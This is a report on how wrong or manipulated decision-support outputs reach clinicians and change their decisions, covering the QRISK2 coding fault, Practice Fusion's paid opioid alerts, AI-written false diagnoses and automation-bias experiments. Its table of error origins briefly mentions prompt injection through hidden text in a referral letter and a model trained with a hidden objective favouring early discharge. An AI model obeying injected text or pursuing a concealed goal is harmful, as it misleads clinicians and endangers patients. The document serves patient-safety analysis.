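# Wrong or manipulated AI recommendations shown to clinicians, and their effect on clinical decisions

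## How does an AI recommendation reach a clinician, and where can it go wrong?

Clinical decision support is software that gives a clinician information or advice about a particular patient. The simplest kind is a fixed rule, such as a warning that two drugs interact. Other systems calculate a risk score or mark suspicious areas on a scan. The newest systems draft diagnoses, letters and treatment plans using a large language model (LLM), an AI model trained on very large amounts of text that writes by predicting what comes next.

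In most of these uses a clinician still makes the decision, and regulators rely on that. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare* (Strong, Rogers and colleagues, 2026) reviews 140 studies and describes three common arrangements. The software assists the clinician or acts as a second reader, sorts patients by urgency, or proposes an output that a clinician has to check and sign. The European Union's AI Act requires high-risk systems to allow effective human oversight. How much that oversight can achieve depends partly on what caused the wrong output.

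### From patient data to decision

Ellen Marsh, an invented 61-year-old patient, comes to an emergency department with nausea, breathlessness and chest tightness. A nurse takes blood to measure troponin, a protein that damaged heart muscle releases. The result is 38 nanograms per litre, above the laboratory's upper limit. A model uses that result, her age, her history and her heart tracing to estimate her chance of a heart attack or death within 30 days. If everything works, the doctor reads "18% risk. Not low risk. Repeat troponin in 3 hours" and keeps her in hospital.

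The first possible error is in the patient data. Suppose the nurse swaps two labels and puts Mrs Marsh's name on another patient's tube. The laboratory measures that blood correctly and reports a troponin of 4. Every later step works as intended, and the screen shows a 2% risk.

The next step is data mapping, which matches the codes that hospitals use for tests, drugs and diagnoses to the inputs of a rule or model. If the laboratory introduces a new troponin test under a new code and nobody updates the mapping, the software finds no troponin result for Mrs Marsh, fills the gap with a normal value and shows 3%.

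Wright, Hickman and colleagues (2016), in *Analysis of clinical decision support system malfunctions*, traced a fault of this sort at Brigham and Women's Hospital in Boston. A reminder there prompted doctors to order yearly thyroid tests for patients on amiodarone, a heart-rhythm drug that often disturbs the thyroid. In November 2009 the drug's internal code changed from 40 to 7099, but the reminder's rule still used the old one. Patients already on the drug also kept the old code, so the reminders dwindled instead of stopping at once. The fault was not discovered until February 2013, when one of the researchers happened to demonstrate the feature to outsiders. The team estimated that about 9,800 reminders had failed to appear. Wright, Nelson and colleagues (2022), in *Clinical decision support malfunctions related to medication routes*, later collected nine malfunctions involving the way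 a drug enters the body. Some produced false alerts and others suppressed true ones.

The model itself may be at fault. Its developers may have trained it mainly on men with crushing chest pain, so that symptoms like Mrs Marsh's were rare in the training data, and it estimates her risk at 1%. *Artificial intelligence, bias and clinical safety* (2019) describes how a usually reliable system may give a confident low-risk prediction on unfamiliar input, with no sign that anything is wrong.

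Other software turns the model's output into the advice shown on screen, and it can introduce errors. If a model returns 0.18, meaning 18%, but an upgraded program treats that figure as a percentage already, the screen will show "0.18% risk. Low risk". At the Boston hospital, a database problem in an external drug-classification service had a comparable effect. The service began to return no drugs for the antiplatelet class, which includes aspirin, so a reminder recommended these drugs for heart patients who were already taking them. Wright and colleagues estimate that this produced almost 70,000 surplus reminders in 19 days. People notice a nonsensical alert much sooner than a missing one. Users complained about these reminders almost at once, whereas the missing thyroid reminders had gone unnoticed for more than three years.

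A recommendation can reach the screen intact and still be displayed in a misleading way. For example, a narrow column could cut "Low risk excluded. Repeat troponin in 3 hours" to "Low risk", which reverses its meaning. A subtler problem occurs when designers show only the most likely answer. *What Does It Mean for a Medical AI System to Be Right?* (Gitau, 2026) gives the example of a bone-marrow cell to which a model assigns a 52% probability of one type and 48% of another. The pathologist sees only the first type and can't tell from the display that the probabilities were nearly equal.

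The doctor then judges the case, and that judgement can also change the estimate on the screen, because some chest-pain scores include the doctor's own level of suspicion. If a doctor who has already decided on indigestion enters "low suspicion", the estimate drops to 6% and seems to confirm the doctor's opinion, even though that opinion is what lowered it.

The last step is the order or note. An LLM drafts Mrs Marsh's discharge summary and adds "second troponin normal", although nobody did a second test. This is a hallucination, which is plausible model output that is false or has no basis in the input. If the doctor signs the summary, the sentence becomes part of her record and enters the chain again as patient data at her next visit.

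### Output integrity and accuracy

Output integrity means that the clinician sees what a correctly working system should have produced from true patient data, unaltered on the way. Model accuracy is how often the model's answers agree with some reference answer. In the case of the misplaced decimal, the model's answer for Mrs Marsh was right but the display was wrong. English general practices had a real problem of this type when their software showed wrong scores from QRISK2, a heart-risk calculator whose published formula was sound. In the case of the model trained on men, the estimate itself is bad and the screen shows it unaltered, so an engineer who inspected every step between model and display would find no fault.

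Computer security uses the term more narrowly. Security Boulevard's *Reviewing the OWASP Machine Learning Top 10 Risks* (2023) summarises a list from OWASP, a non-profit that publishes security guidance. On that list, an "output integrity attack" is one in which an intruder gains access to a model's output and falsifies it. OWASP's *Runtime conventional security threats* recommends ordinary security controls against this, for instance against someone who intercepts data on its way into or out of the model. These controls are worth having, but they would not help with the swapped labels, where nobody tampered with anything, so the clinical definition has to start from true patient data.

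A single accuracy figure can also mislead. Gitau gives the example of multiple myeloma, a blood cancer whose diagnosis depends partly on whether plasma cells make up at least 10% of the bone marrow. Experienced specialists disagree about which borderline cells count, so a model with 94% accuracy has matched one disputable set of human labels 94% of the time. High accuracy can also hide a failure to detect rare cells. If 5% of the cells in a sample are plasma cells, a model that never identifies one is still 95% accurate.

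### Where corrupted outputs come from

The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) treats malicious use and malfunctions as separate sources of risk. A finer division is more useful for advice on a clinician's screen, because different people could prevent the error depending on its origin. Any of the six origins below can put the words "low risk" beside Mrs Marsh's name.

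| Origin | How it could happen to Mrs Marsh | Where prevention has to act |
|---|---|---|
| Software fault | An upgrade turns 0.18 into 0.18% | Tests after every change; monitoring for odd patterns in the output |
| Bad input | Two blood tubes carry each other's labels | Identity checks at the bedside; checks for implausible values |
| Model error | The training data contained few patients like her | Better data; evaluation on local patients; withholding doubtful outputs |
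| Commercial influence | A payer who wants fewer admissions has the "low risk" cut-off raised | Disclosure of payments; independent control of clinical content |
| Attack | An intruder changes the result, or hidden text in a referral letter acts as an instruction to an LLM (prompt injection) | Access controls; separation of instructions from patient data |
| Hidden objective | Training has built into the model a tendency to favour early discharge, without its users' knowledge | Control over training; tests for behaviour that appears only in some conditions |

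Strictly, a model error leaves output integrity intact, since a correctly working system can still make a bad estimate. The table includes it because the doctor cannot tell it apart from the other five. Commercial influence and hidden objectives are also hard to classify, because every component may be doing exactly what somebody wanted. They count as integrity failures only if a "correctly working" system means one that serves the patient, as clinicians presumably assume.

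Ordinary software faults have several causes. Wright, Ai and colleagues (2018), in *Clinical decision support alert malfunctions*, found similar patterns across organisations and record systems, including updates to codes, upgrades, moves from one computing environment to another, and badly conceived rules. *A Systematic Approach to Screen, Identify, and Correct Malfunctioning Interruptive Alerts* (2025) adds changes in clinical recommendations, which can make a rule wrong even when its code stays the same.

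The origin of an error also affects who could discover it. A mapping fault affects every patient with the same code, so a hospital that plots its alerts over time has some chance of spotting it. A swapped label affects only two patients and doesn't change those totals. An attacker can target a single patient and choose a believable number. The emergency doctor sees only a percentage and a short phrase, which look the same whether the error came from a careless upgrade or a bribe.

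### How people respond to wrong advice

Automation bias is the tendency to follow automated advice too readily and to discount evidence against it. Researchers first studied it in aviation and other work where people monitor automated equipment. In *Automation Bias*, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues tested pilots of aircraft with computerised cockpits in simulated flights. They described the underlying habit as using automated cues instead of actively searching for information.

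Two kinds of error follow from it. A commission error means acting on wrong automated advice, as when the doctor reads "low risk" and sends Mrs Marsh home despite the raised troponin on the results page. An omission error means failing to act because the system gave no prompt, as when the reminder to repeat her troponin never appears and the doctor forgets the test. *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists* (van Zyl, 2026) uses the same terms for AI in psychological practice, and the experiment in *Automation bias in electronic prescribing* found both kinds of error when people prescribed with faulty alerts.

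The opposite error is under-reliance, in which clinicians reject correct advice, often for understandable reasons. *Reducing Alert Fatigue by Sharing Low-Level Alerts With Patients* (2020) describes how too many irrelevant alerts lead clinicians to override the relevant ones. For example, a doctor who has seen half the patients in the waiting room flagged may dismiss a sound risk estimate of 18%.

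An error is visible if a reviewer could recognise it from the screen, the patient record or ordinary medical knowledge. After one software upgrade in Boston, the record of a healthy two-month-old boy contained suggestions for mammograms, which anyone could see was wrong without training. The "0.18%" is also visible, but only to a doctor who opens the laboratory results. The swapped label is invisible because the record and the screen contain the same false number.

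### The case for human review

The argument for review is that people and software tend to fail in different ways, so each can catch some of the other's mistakes. A little arithmetic shows how much this depends on the reviewer. Let *e* be the share of outputs that are wrong, *c* the share of those that the reviewer catches, and *r* the share of correct outputs that the reviewer wrongly rejects. The share of wrong decisions after review is then

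*e*(1 − *c*) + (1 − *e*)*r*

In a hypothetical example, if software is wrong in 5% of cases, a reviewer who catches 90% of its errors and never rejects good advice reduces wrong decisions to 0.5%. A reviewer who catches only half of the errors and rejects 3% of the good advice raises wrong decisions to about 5.4%, slightly worse than with no review.

Strong and colleagues counted 87 studies that compared clinicians with and without AI, and 76 of them reported a benefit. Most of the evidence, however, concerns short-term performance on single tasks. Clinicians using AI can also do better on average while accepting most of its wrong outputs, because correct outputs are much more common, so *c* has to be measured in experiments that deliberately show people wrong advice.

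Review can work only if the reviewer has independent information, time, skill and a reason to doubt. Aviation research suggests that independent information alone is not enough. In *Automation*, a report to NASA on work from the 1990s, Skitka describes a simulated flight task with 80 students. Half had an automated aid, and they knew that it was fallible and that their gauges were always accurate. The aid gave six wrong instructions, and the students followed an average of 3.9 of them, even though the correct reading was in front of them. The aid also failed to announce six events. Students with the aid missed an average of 2.4 of those, compared with 0.2 for students without it. Yet across all 100 events the group with the aid did better, with about 89 correct responses against 84, so they had some reason to rely on it.

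In a second experiment, Skitka tested several remedies. Adding a second crew member, telling participants they must verify the aid's directives, and showing the word "Verify" on the display made no difference. Explaining automation bias beforehand lowered commission errors from 3.8 to 2.6 out of six but left omission errors unchanged. The participants were students with no patients or passengers at stake, and professionals may behave differently. Still, correct information elsewhere on the screen may not be enough for clinicians to catch a wrong recommendation.

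Time matters because checking medical advice usually takes longer than glancing at a gauge. *Automation bias and verification complexity* (Lyell and Coiera, 2017) reviewed earlier studies and found automation bias even when people had only one task, typically a diagnosis that was complicated to verify. For Mrs Marsh, a proper check means opening the results, reading the heart tracing and perhaps talking to her again, while other patients wait.

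Clinicians who use AI may lose the skills they need to check it. Van Zyl cites a study of doctors who had used AI to find growths during colonoscopy. When they later worked without it, their detection rate was 22%, down from 28% before they started using AI. A before-and-after comparison cannot rule out other causes, but the drop is worrying for anyone who relies on those doctors to notice what the AI misses.

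A reason to doubt the output is probably the hardest condition to meet, and reliable software makes it harder. According to *Artificial intelligence, bias and clinical safety*, people are least likely to catch errors when the system has generally been reliable, when they have several tasks at once and when their shift is nearly over. The bias is reportedly strongest when the software advises that a case is normal, which is what Mrs Marsh's doctor reads. If the software is right 99 times in 100 and the doctor sees 30 such patients a shift, a wrong output appears about once every three or four shifts. The doctor may not find out about the error, because a patient who is sent home as "low risk" and has a heart attack two days later may well go to a different hospital.

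## What happened when real decision support showed doctors wrong advice?

In two well-documented cases, doctors worked for years with decision support that gave wrong advice. British general practitioners (GPs) used a faulty heart-risk calculator from 2009 to 2016, and from 2016 to 2019 American doctors saw treatment alerts that a drug company had paid for and helped to design. The calculator applied a published formula and the alerts followed fixed rules, so neither case involved a modern AI model. But in both cases a clinician read the output and made the decision, which is the safeguard that hospitals now rely on for AI. A smaller incident that came to light in 2025 did involve AI-written text.

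### The QRISK2 calculator in SystmOne

QRISK2 estimates a person's chance of having a heart attack or stroke in the next ten years. The company ClinRisk developed it, and the software firm TPP built it into SystmOne, the record system used by about 2,600 general practices. The score matters most near a treatment cut-off. In 2014 NICE, which writes treatment guidelines for England, lowered the risk at which doctors should consider statins (drugs that reduce cholesterol) from 20% to 10%.

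The calculator uses the patient's other conditions as inputs. A GP could enter these by hand or let SystmOne fill in the form from the record, which stores each diagnosis as a code. Digital Health's *QRisk2 in TPP "fixed" but up to 270,000 patients affected* (2016) gives TPP's explanation of what went wrong. According to TPP, some codes were missing from the tool before TPP integrated it, and there were mistakes in the translation between Read 2, the code set QRISK2 used, and CTV3, the one SystmOne used.

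Errors in handling the codes could push a score either way. Take a hypothetical patient with rheumatoid arthritis, which raises heart risk. If the code for her condition is missing from the tool's list, the software leaves that box empty and she scores 8% instead of 11%. If the translation table wrongly matches osteoarthritis, a different joint disease, to rheumatoid arthritis, a patient with osteoarthritis scores 11% instead of 8%. The formula calculates correctly both times. Scores were right when a GP cleared the form and entered everything by hand, because this bypassed the codes. The online version of QRISK2 was also right.

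NHS England wrote to GPs about the fault, and *In full*, in the GP magazine Pulse, reproduces the letter. According to the letter, the errors also affected searches that used QRISK2 scores to pick out patients from a practice's whole list. This is arguably worse than a wrong score on the screen, because if the fault lowered a woman's score, she would be missing from the list of high-risk patients and her GP would have no score to question.

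Some of the problems dated from 2009. NHS England's letter says that TPP identified them in April 2016, but GP leaders quoted in Pulse's *Practices blocked from using CV risk tool on IT system following errors* recalled pop-up messages warning of possible inaccuracy for some months beforehand. GPs learned the scale of the problem on 29 April. In May the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA), which regulates medical devices in Britain, directed TPP to disable the calculator and said it would investigate why the tool had stayed active for so long. TPP then created new code mappings with help from the MHRA and the national health data centre. On 9 June the MHRA (2016) confirmed that the problem was fixed. It said that scores might have been too high or too low and that the overall risk to patients was low.

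TPP put the number of affected patients at 260,000 to 270,000, or about 100 in each practice. That figure needs care because 100 was also NHS England's estimate of how many patients an average practice might have to review. The reviews mostly covered people whose old and new scores fell on different sides of a treatment cut-off. The new scores used current data, so a man who scored 8% in 2010 could score above 10% by 2016 only because he was six years older. The count therefore probably includes some people whose original score was about right, and it may leave out others whose score was wrong by too little to matter.

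NHS England told practices to start with patients who were not on statins and whose new score was 20% or more. For people who were taking statins but now scored below 10%, nobody could work out what their risk would have been without treatment, because statins lower cholesterol, which lowers the score. The letter advised GPs to tell patients this and let them choose whether to stay on the drug or try stopping it.

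The clean-up took much longer than the repair. NHS England's *Enhanced service specification* (2017) gave practices until the end of October 2017 to start any treatment found necessary in the reviews. TPP funded a payment of £6.50 per affected patient, a total of less than £1.8 million even if practices claimed for everyone.

### Practice Fusion's paid alerts

Practice Fusion, a San Francisco company, gave doctors its record system for free and earned part of its income from drug companies, which paid it to create decision support alerts. The fullest account of one such deal is the US Department of Justice's *Statement of Facts* (2020), which Practice Fusion accepted as true when it settled the case. The court papers call the customer "Pharma Co. X". Reuters, citing unnamed sources, identified it as Purdue Pharma, the maker of OxyContin, according to the Los Angeles Times' *In secret deal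 with drugmaker, health-records tool pushed opioids to doctors* (2020).

The customer sold extended-release opioids, which act for longer than ordinary opioids and carry a greater risk of overdose. The talks began in 2013 and at first included a tool to help doctors screen patients for the risk of opioid abuse, but the companies didn't pursue it. By March 2015 Practice Fusion was offering an alert built around the "brand objectives" of three opioid products. It was aimed at patients who had never taken opioids and patients on immediate-release opioids, which were less dangerous and less profitable. One employee calculated that the alert would bring the customer 2,777 more patients and $8.5 million to $11.3 million in revenue. He then told colleagues to leave the expected return out of the written proposal and explain it to the client in person.

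The contract took effect in March 2016 and was worth $959,700. It stated that the project would follow national guidelines and would not encourage use of the drug company's products. Meanwhile, the drug company's marketing staff were editing the alert. At their request, a Practice Fusion employee who was not a physician added extended-release opioids to the treatment options. The chief medical officer, who had no experience treating pain, approved the change. Also in March 2016, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the US public health agency, published a guideline that preferred non-opioid treatment for chronic pain and advised doctors who did start opioids to begin with the immediate-release kind. Staff at both companies read the guideline while designing the alert but did not adopt its recommendations.

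The program went live on 6 July 2016 and had three stages. The first alert prompted the doctor to record a pain score from zero to ten. If the patient had chronic pain, or had scored four or more at least twice in three months, a second alert suggested a longer questionnaire about the pain. The last alert prompted the doctor to make a treatment plan and offered a drop-down menu of nine options, including physical therapy, non-opioid painkillers, surgery and referral to a specialist. One option was "Opioid Therapy", with short-acting and extended-release opioids in brackets.

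That menu gave extended-release opioids the same standing as physical therapy, whether or not the pain was severe and even for patients who had never taken an opioid. This was its fault, though nothing on it was false in the way that a wrong risk score is. By the end of November 2016, the alerts had appeared during 21 million visits to 97,000 clinicians, an average of more than 200 visits per clinician in under five months. By the spring of 2019, the total was about 230 million alerts.

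At a meeting in December 2016, Practice Fusion told its customer, a drug company, that prescriptions were shifting from immediate-release to extended-release opioids. It also said that pain had fallen in only 39% of patients on extended-release opioids, the lowest share for any treatment it compared. Doctors may give these drugs to patients whose pain is hardest to treat, so the figure does not prove that the drugs worked less well. A lawyer for the drug company who attended the meeting had reservations and considered pausing the program. Practice Fusion then gathered material for a legal review, but the material did not explain the program's commercial purpose, and the alerts continued.

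Federal investigators uncovered the scheme through a case about another health record company's false certification. The Practice Fusion inquiry branched off from that case in March 2017, according to Bricker Graydon's *EHR vendor Practice Fusion agrees to $145 million settlement*, a law firm's summary. Practice Fusion volunteered nothing, and the US Department of Justice's *Deferred Prosecution Agreement* (2020) records that it repeatedly told the government it had found nothing troubling. Prosecutors eventually carried out part of their investigation covertly, according to the agreement. The company cooperated and removed its sponsored alerts only after prosecutors announced in spring 2019 that they were ready to bring charges.

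In January 2020 Practice Fusion, a vendor of electronic health records, agreed to pay $145 million. It admitted soliciting and receiving kickbacks, meaning illegal payments for recommending a product, in exchange for using its software to influence opioid prescribing. About $26 million resolved the criminal case, which was the first against a vendor of electronic health records. The remaining $118.6 million settled civil claims, which also concerned thirteen other sponsored alerts and false statements about the software's certification, according to the US Department of Justice's *Electronic Health Records Vendor to Pay $145 Million*. Practice Fusion admitted only the opioid deal, so the other claims remain allegations.

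### A false diagnosis in a London record

The 2025 incident involved a single patient. Nolan (2025), in *UK health service AI tool generated a set of false diagnoses*, reported for Fortune that a healthy London man in his mid-twenties was invited to diabetic eye screening although he did not have diabetes. At a routine blood test the next day, the nurse questioned the diagnosis and went through his record with him.

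The false entry was a summary by Annie, an AI tool that Anima Health sells to general practices for processing incoming documents. It had appeared around the time the man went to hospital with severe tonsillitis. The summary described chest pain and breathlessness from probable heart disease, along with type 2 diabetes and a list of drugs with doses, but did not mention tonsillitis. It gave the sender as "Health Hospital" on "456 Care Road" in "Health City".

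Fortune saw the records, and Matthew Noble, a doctor who spoke for the NHS, confirmed the error and called it a one-off human mistake. A staff member checking the summaries had noticed the error and started to correct it, but was distracted and saved the original version. Another NHS employee told Fortune that such slips are "fairly inevitable" if the software produces completely inaccurate summaries. Both explanations can be true, since the software invented the diagnoses and a person then filed them. The link to the screening invitation is a strong inference, because the man had no other reason to be on a list of people with diabetes.

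Patients have caught similar mistakes in notes from AI scribes, which listen to a consultation and write it up. The Next Web's *AI scribes are getting drug names and diagnoses wrong in NHS records* describes a 2026 warning from Healthwatch England, the official patient watchdog. One patient's test result read "null demyelination", meaning no sign of one kind of nerve damage. The scribe dropped the word "null", and the patient was told they had the condition.

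### Why review did not expose the errors sooner

GPs could in principle have noticed the QRISK2 fault. They were able to clear the form and fill it in by hand, so they could presumably also see what the software had entered, and comparing the form with the patient's record would have revealed a missing diagnosis. But automatic filling is meant to save GPs the work of checking the record. The score itself didn't look suspicious, because 8% is as believable as 11%. Later events would not have revealed the error either, since most people with either score will go ten years without a heart attack or stroke. Doctors also saw few of the affected patients at a time. If a practice's 100 patients came at a steady rate over seven years, all its doctors together saw slightly more than one a month.

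It is still surprising that the fault lasted until 2016, given the number of practices. If each of the 2,600 practices had only a one-in-a-thousand chance of noticing a wrong score over that period, and they noticed independently, the chance that at least one would do so was about 93%. Some GPs probably did see an odd score, but correcting one patient's form would have helped only that patient. To expose the fault, a GP would have had to suspect the software rather than a slip in the record and report the problem, and somebody at TPP would have had to take the report seriously. The earlier pop-up warnings suggest that TPP had some doubts before April 2016, though it is unclear what prompted them. A routine automated check that ran the same patients through the online calculator would have revealed the discrepancy directly.

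Doctors could see the menu in the Practice Fusion alerts. Anyone who knew the CDC guideline could recognize that the menu gave extended-release opioids too much prominence, and could choose something else. But doctors could not see the payment or the marketing department's edits. Each prescription could look reasonable on its own, and the shift towards extended-release opioids was apparent only in the totals, which Practice Fusion had and individual doctors did not. Some doctors may hardly have noticed the alerts. When the Los Angeles Times report appeared, Jamie Weisman, a dermatologist near Atlanta, had used the system for five years and did not recall seeing one, although a dermatologist may have few patients whose pain scores would trigger it.

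The commercial purpose of the alerts was secret, but the alerts themselves were not. In 2017 researchers from Practice Fusion and Purdue publicly announced a study of an online pain tool with identical features. Doctors could not have discovered the purpose by looking at their screens, no matter how many of them looked. The people who knew the purpose worked for the two companies.

The London summary was by far the easiest to recognise as wrong, and the reviewer did recognise it, but the false diagnosis still entered the record. An experiment would probably have counted this error as caught. A useful measure of *c*, the reviewer's catch rate, has to count only corrections that are saved. The nurse who later found the error had an advantage over any reviewer working from documents, because the patient was in the room and could say that he wasn't diabetic.

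### Exposure and harm

A patient is exposed when a clinician sees or files wrong output about them. Establishing harm is much harder, because it requires showing that the output changed the patient's care and that the change hurt them.

| Case | Documented exposure | Documented change in care | Documented injury |
|---|---|---|---|
| QRISK2 | 260,000 to 270,000 patients, by TPP's count | Record reviews; some treatment decisions reopened | No individual case in the official statements |
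| Practice Fusion | 7.5 million patients by November 2016 | More prescriptions for extended-release opioids | No individual case in the Statement of Facts |
| London record | One patient | Mistaken invitation to eye screening | Brief worry |

*The NHS's digital blind spot* (Grimes and Oskrochi, 2025) cites QRISK2 as an example of poorly designed systems that have "already harmed patients". The public evidence is weaker than that claim, though it may well be true. NHS England's tests suggested that the average gap between old and new scores was fairly small, and TPP expected that only a "handful" of patients had crossed a treatment cut-off because of the error. If that meant five patients per practice, the total would still be 13,000 people. Grant Ingrams, a GP who spoke for the profession on computer systems, told Pulse that there was potential harm in both directions. Some people might have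 had a heart attack or stroke without the statin they should have been offered, while others might have had side effects from a statin they did not need.

The evidence that advice changed treatment is stronger for Practice Fusion. The company admitted that its alerts led to additional prescriptions, and Bricker Graydon put the number in the tens of thousands, based on the company's analysis. According to the Statement of Facts, clinicians who received the alerts also prescribed extended-release opioids at a higher rate than those who did not. The alerts may not explain all of that difference, because the later ones appeared only for patients in pain, and doctors who treat many such patients would prescribe more opioids anyway. Some patients who received the additional prescriptions may have become dependent or overdosed, but the settlement did not require anyone to trace them.

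Even perfect records could not identify the people harmed by the QRISK2 error. If 1,000 patients with a true ten-year risk of 11% went without statins because the screen showed 8%, about 110 of them would have a heart attack or stroke within ten years. If statins would have prevented a quarter of these, the error caused roughly 28, but no doctor could tell which patients those were.

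## How much does a wrong recommendation change clinicians' decisions?

British and American doctors saw wrong advice from QRISK2 and Practice Fusion for years, but it is hard to tell how many of their decisions it changed. Experiments are better suited to that question because the researchers know the right answer to every case and usually choose which cases come with wrong advice. Most are vignette studies, in which clinicians make decisions about written cases or images instead of their own patients. The results vary widely. In a mammography experiment, some radiologists' rate of correct ratings was 60 percentage points lower when the advice was wrong, while in a pathology experiment wrong advice overturned correct judgements at a rate of about 7%. Much of that difference comes from what the researchers counted.

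### Wrong suggestions on mammograms

In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale on which 1 means nothing abnormal and 5 means that cancer is very likely. Each image came with a suggested category that the radiologists believed was from an AI system, but the researchers had chosen the suggestions themselves. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust the system. Of the remaining 40, 12 were wrong.

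Inexperienced readers rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. Moderately experienced readers rated 81.3% and 24.8% correctly, and very experienced readers 82.3% and 45.5%. Of the 12 mammograms with wrong suggestions, an inexperienced reader typically got two or three right, and a very experienced reader five or six. There were only five very experienced readers. They had more than 15 years of experience on average, according to *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* (2023), a press release from the Radiological Society of North America.

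These figures are the most quoted on the subject, but they need careful interpretation. Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion?*, a critical review of AI and clinical reasoning, points out that an error rate of 12 in 40 is far above that of systems in clinical use, and that nobody's health depended on the readings. Some of the wrong ratings might not have changed a patient's care, since women in categories 1 and 2 both return to routine screening. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* (2026), a simulation with breast-imaging residents, addresses this by grouping the categories by what happens to the patient next.

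A bigger limitation, which the researchers acknowledged according to the trade publication Diagnostic Imaging, is that the radiologists never read the mammograms without suggestions. The 60-point difference for inexperienced readers therefore combines the harm from wrong suggestions with the help from right ones. If, for example, these readers would have rated 60% of the mammograms correctly on their own, right suggestions raised their accuracy by about 20 points and wrong ones lowered it by about 40.

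Two smaller studies do include that comparison. Sánchez describes an eye-tracking experiment in which ten breast-screening readers from the National Health Service interpreted 60 examinations with and without AI prompts. On the cancers that the AI missed, the readers' median sensitivity (the share of cancers they detected) was 71% without the AI and 39% with it. These were omission errors, in which the AI did not mark a cancer and readers who might have found it on their own missed it.

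In the other study, *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* (2025), nine readers looked for aneurysms (bulges in arteries) on 20 brain scans, once with AI and once without. On scans where the AI marked an aneurysm that did not exist, inexperienced readers called the scan unremarkable in 19 of 30 readings when they worked alone and in 7 of 30 with AI. The count fell from 18 to 14 for moderately experienced readers. It stayed at 19 for very experienced readers, so the false marks seem to have had no effect on them.

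That last result is hard to reconcile with the mammography experiment, in which the most senior readers still got more than half of the misleading cases wrong. Experience clearly helps, but five radiologists in one study and 30 readings in the other are too few to estimate how much.

Researchers rarely ask image readers why they changed their minds, but *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence* (2026) reports that radiology residents changed ratings for a fairly even mix of reasons. In some cases the AI had drawn their attention to something they had overlooked, and in others they trusted it more than themselves. When they changed only their confidence in a rating, the main reason was trust in the AI. Changes based on trust alone are harder to defend than changes made after the AI points out something overlooked, because the resident has learned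 nothing new about the image.

### Doctors trained to use AI

An obvious remedy is to teach doctors how AI goes wrong. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (Qazi et al., 2026) reports a trial, run in Pakistan in the summer of 2025, of 44 doctors who had already completed a 20-hour course on what LLMs can do, how to prompt them and how to evaluate their output critically. The doctors had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT (GPT-4o) alongside their usual resources. A random half received error-free recommendations. For the other half, the researchers deliberately inserted errors into the recommendations for three of the six cases.

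Three physicians, who didn't know which group each doctor belonged to, graded the answers on the list of possible diagnoses, the evidence for and against them, and the proposed next steps. Doctors with error-free advice scored 84.9% on average, and doctors with flawed advice scored 73.3%. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14.0 points. The first-choice diagnosis was right in 90.5% of cases in the error-free group and 76.1% in the flawed-advice group.

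The 14-point difference probably understates the effect of a wrong recommendation on clinicians who read it. The averages seem to cover all six cases, and both groups had sound advice in three of them. If the groups did equally well on those three, the loss on the other three was about 28 points. Consulting ChatGPT was also optional, and only about 70% of participants did so, according to NEJM Clinician, which summarises research for doctors. Stronger models have replaced GPT-4o, which dates from 2024, but that matters less than usual because the researchers planted the errors.

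The trial shows that wrong AI recommendations can still have a substantial effect on doctors who have had 20 hours of training. It does not show that doctors do worse with AI than without it, since the control group also had AI advice. It also does not show that the course was useless, since there was no untrained group for comparison. A later trial by Qazi's group, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, also lacked an untrained group.

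The closest trial with a no-AI comparison is older. In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024) gave 50 American physicians complex written cases and let half of them use GPT-4, a model from 2023. Sánchez reports median scores of 76% with the model and 74% without it, a difference that could easily be chance. GPT-4 scored 92% on its own, so the physicians who could use it had access to good advice but gained little from it. The cases, grading and doctors differed from those in Qazi's trial, so the similarity between the unaided physicians' 74% and the 73.3% scored by Qazi's misled doctors doesn't show that bad AI advice is no worse than none.

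### Does it matter that the advice comes from AI?

In a reply to Qazi's trial, Zwaan, Rodman and Shimizu objected that any inaccurate information would have had this effect. If a textbook with three wrong pages would have misled the doctors just as badly, the result reflects bad information and has little to do with automation.

Testing the objection requires keeping the advice the same and changing only its apparent source. Gaube, Suresh and colleagues (2021) had already done this in *Do as AI say*, with 138 radiologists and 127 doctors in internal or emergency medicine. Each doctor diagnosed eight patients from a chest X-ray, a short case description and a piece of advice, which was accurate for six patients and inaccurate for two. Human experts wrote all the advice. Half of the doctors believed it came from an AI system, and the rest believed it came from an experienced radiologist.

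Radiologists were right about 40 percentage points more often with accurate advice than with inaccurate advice, and the other doctors about 38 points more often. The stated source of the advice made no detectable difference to either group's accuracy. Radiologists rated the same advice as poorer when they thought an AI had produced it, but this did not protect them when the advice was wrong. How much clinicians say they trust a system is therefore a poor guide to whether they will follow it.

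Zwaan, Rodman and Shimizu seem to be right about how a doctor responds to a single piece of advice. But Gaube's experiment tested only the label. Nobody in it read an LLM's answer, so it can't show whether an LLM's long, fluent answers are more persuasive than a colleague's brief opinion. Doctors also tend to ask a colleague after looking at the case themselves, as Gaube and colleagues note, whereas software often shows its answer first. Even if doctors treat both kinds of advice alike, software can do far more damage, because a mistaken colleague misleads a few doctors, while the faulty calculator in SystmOne was running in about 2,600 practices.

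In the experiment by Gaube and colleagues, each doctor saw only two misleading cases, which is too few to identify the doctors who are more easily misled. Among the radiologists, 28% got both cases wrong and 28% got both right. Among the other doctors, 42% got both wrong and 17% got both right. Chance would produce nearly the same pattern even if the doctors within each group were all equally likely to err. Radiologists were wrong on about half of the misleading cases overall. If each had a 50% chance of error on every case, 25% would get both wrong and 25% would get both right. For the other doctors, whose error rate was about 62%, the same calculation gives 39% and 14%.

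Which X-ray the doctors were reading made a clearer difference. The gap between the effects of good and bad advice was large when the abnormality was in a place that doctors often miss, such as behind the heart or at the very top of the lungs. A doctor who does not know to look there has no independent reason to doubt the advice.

### When patients' outcomes contradict the software

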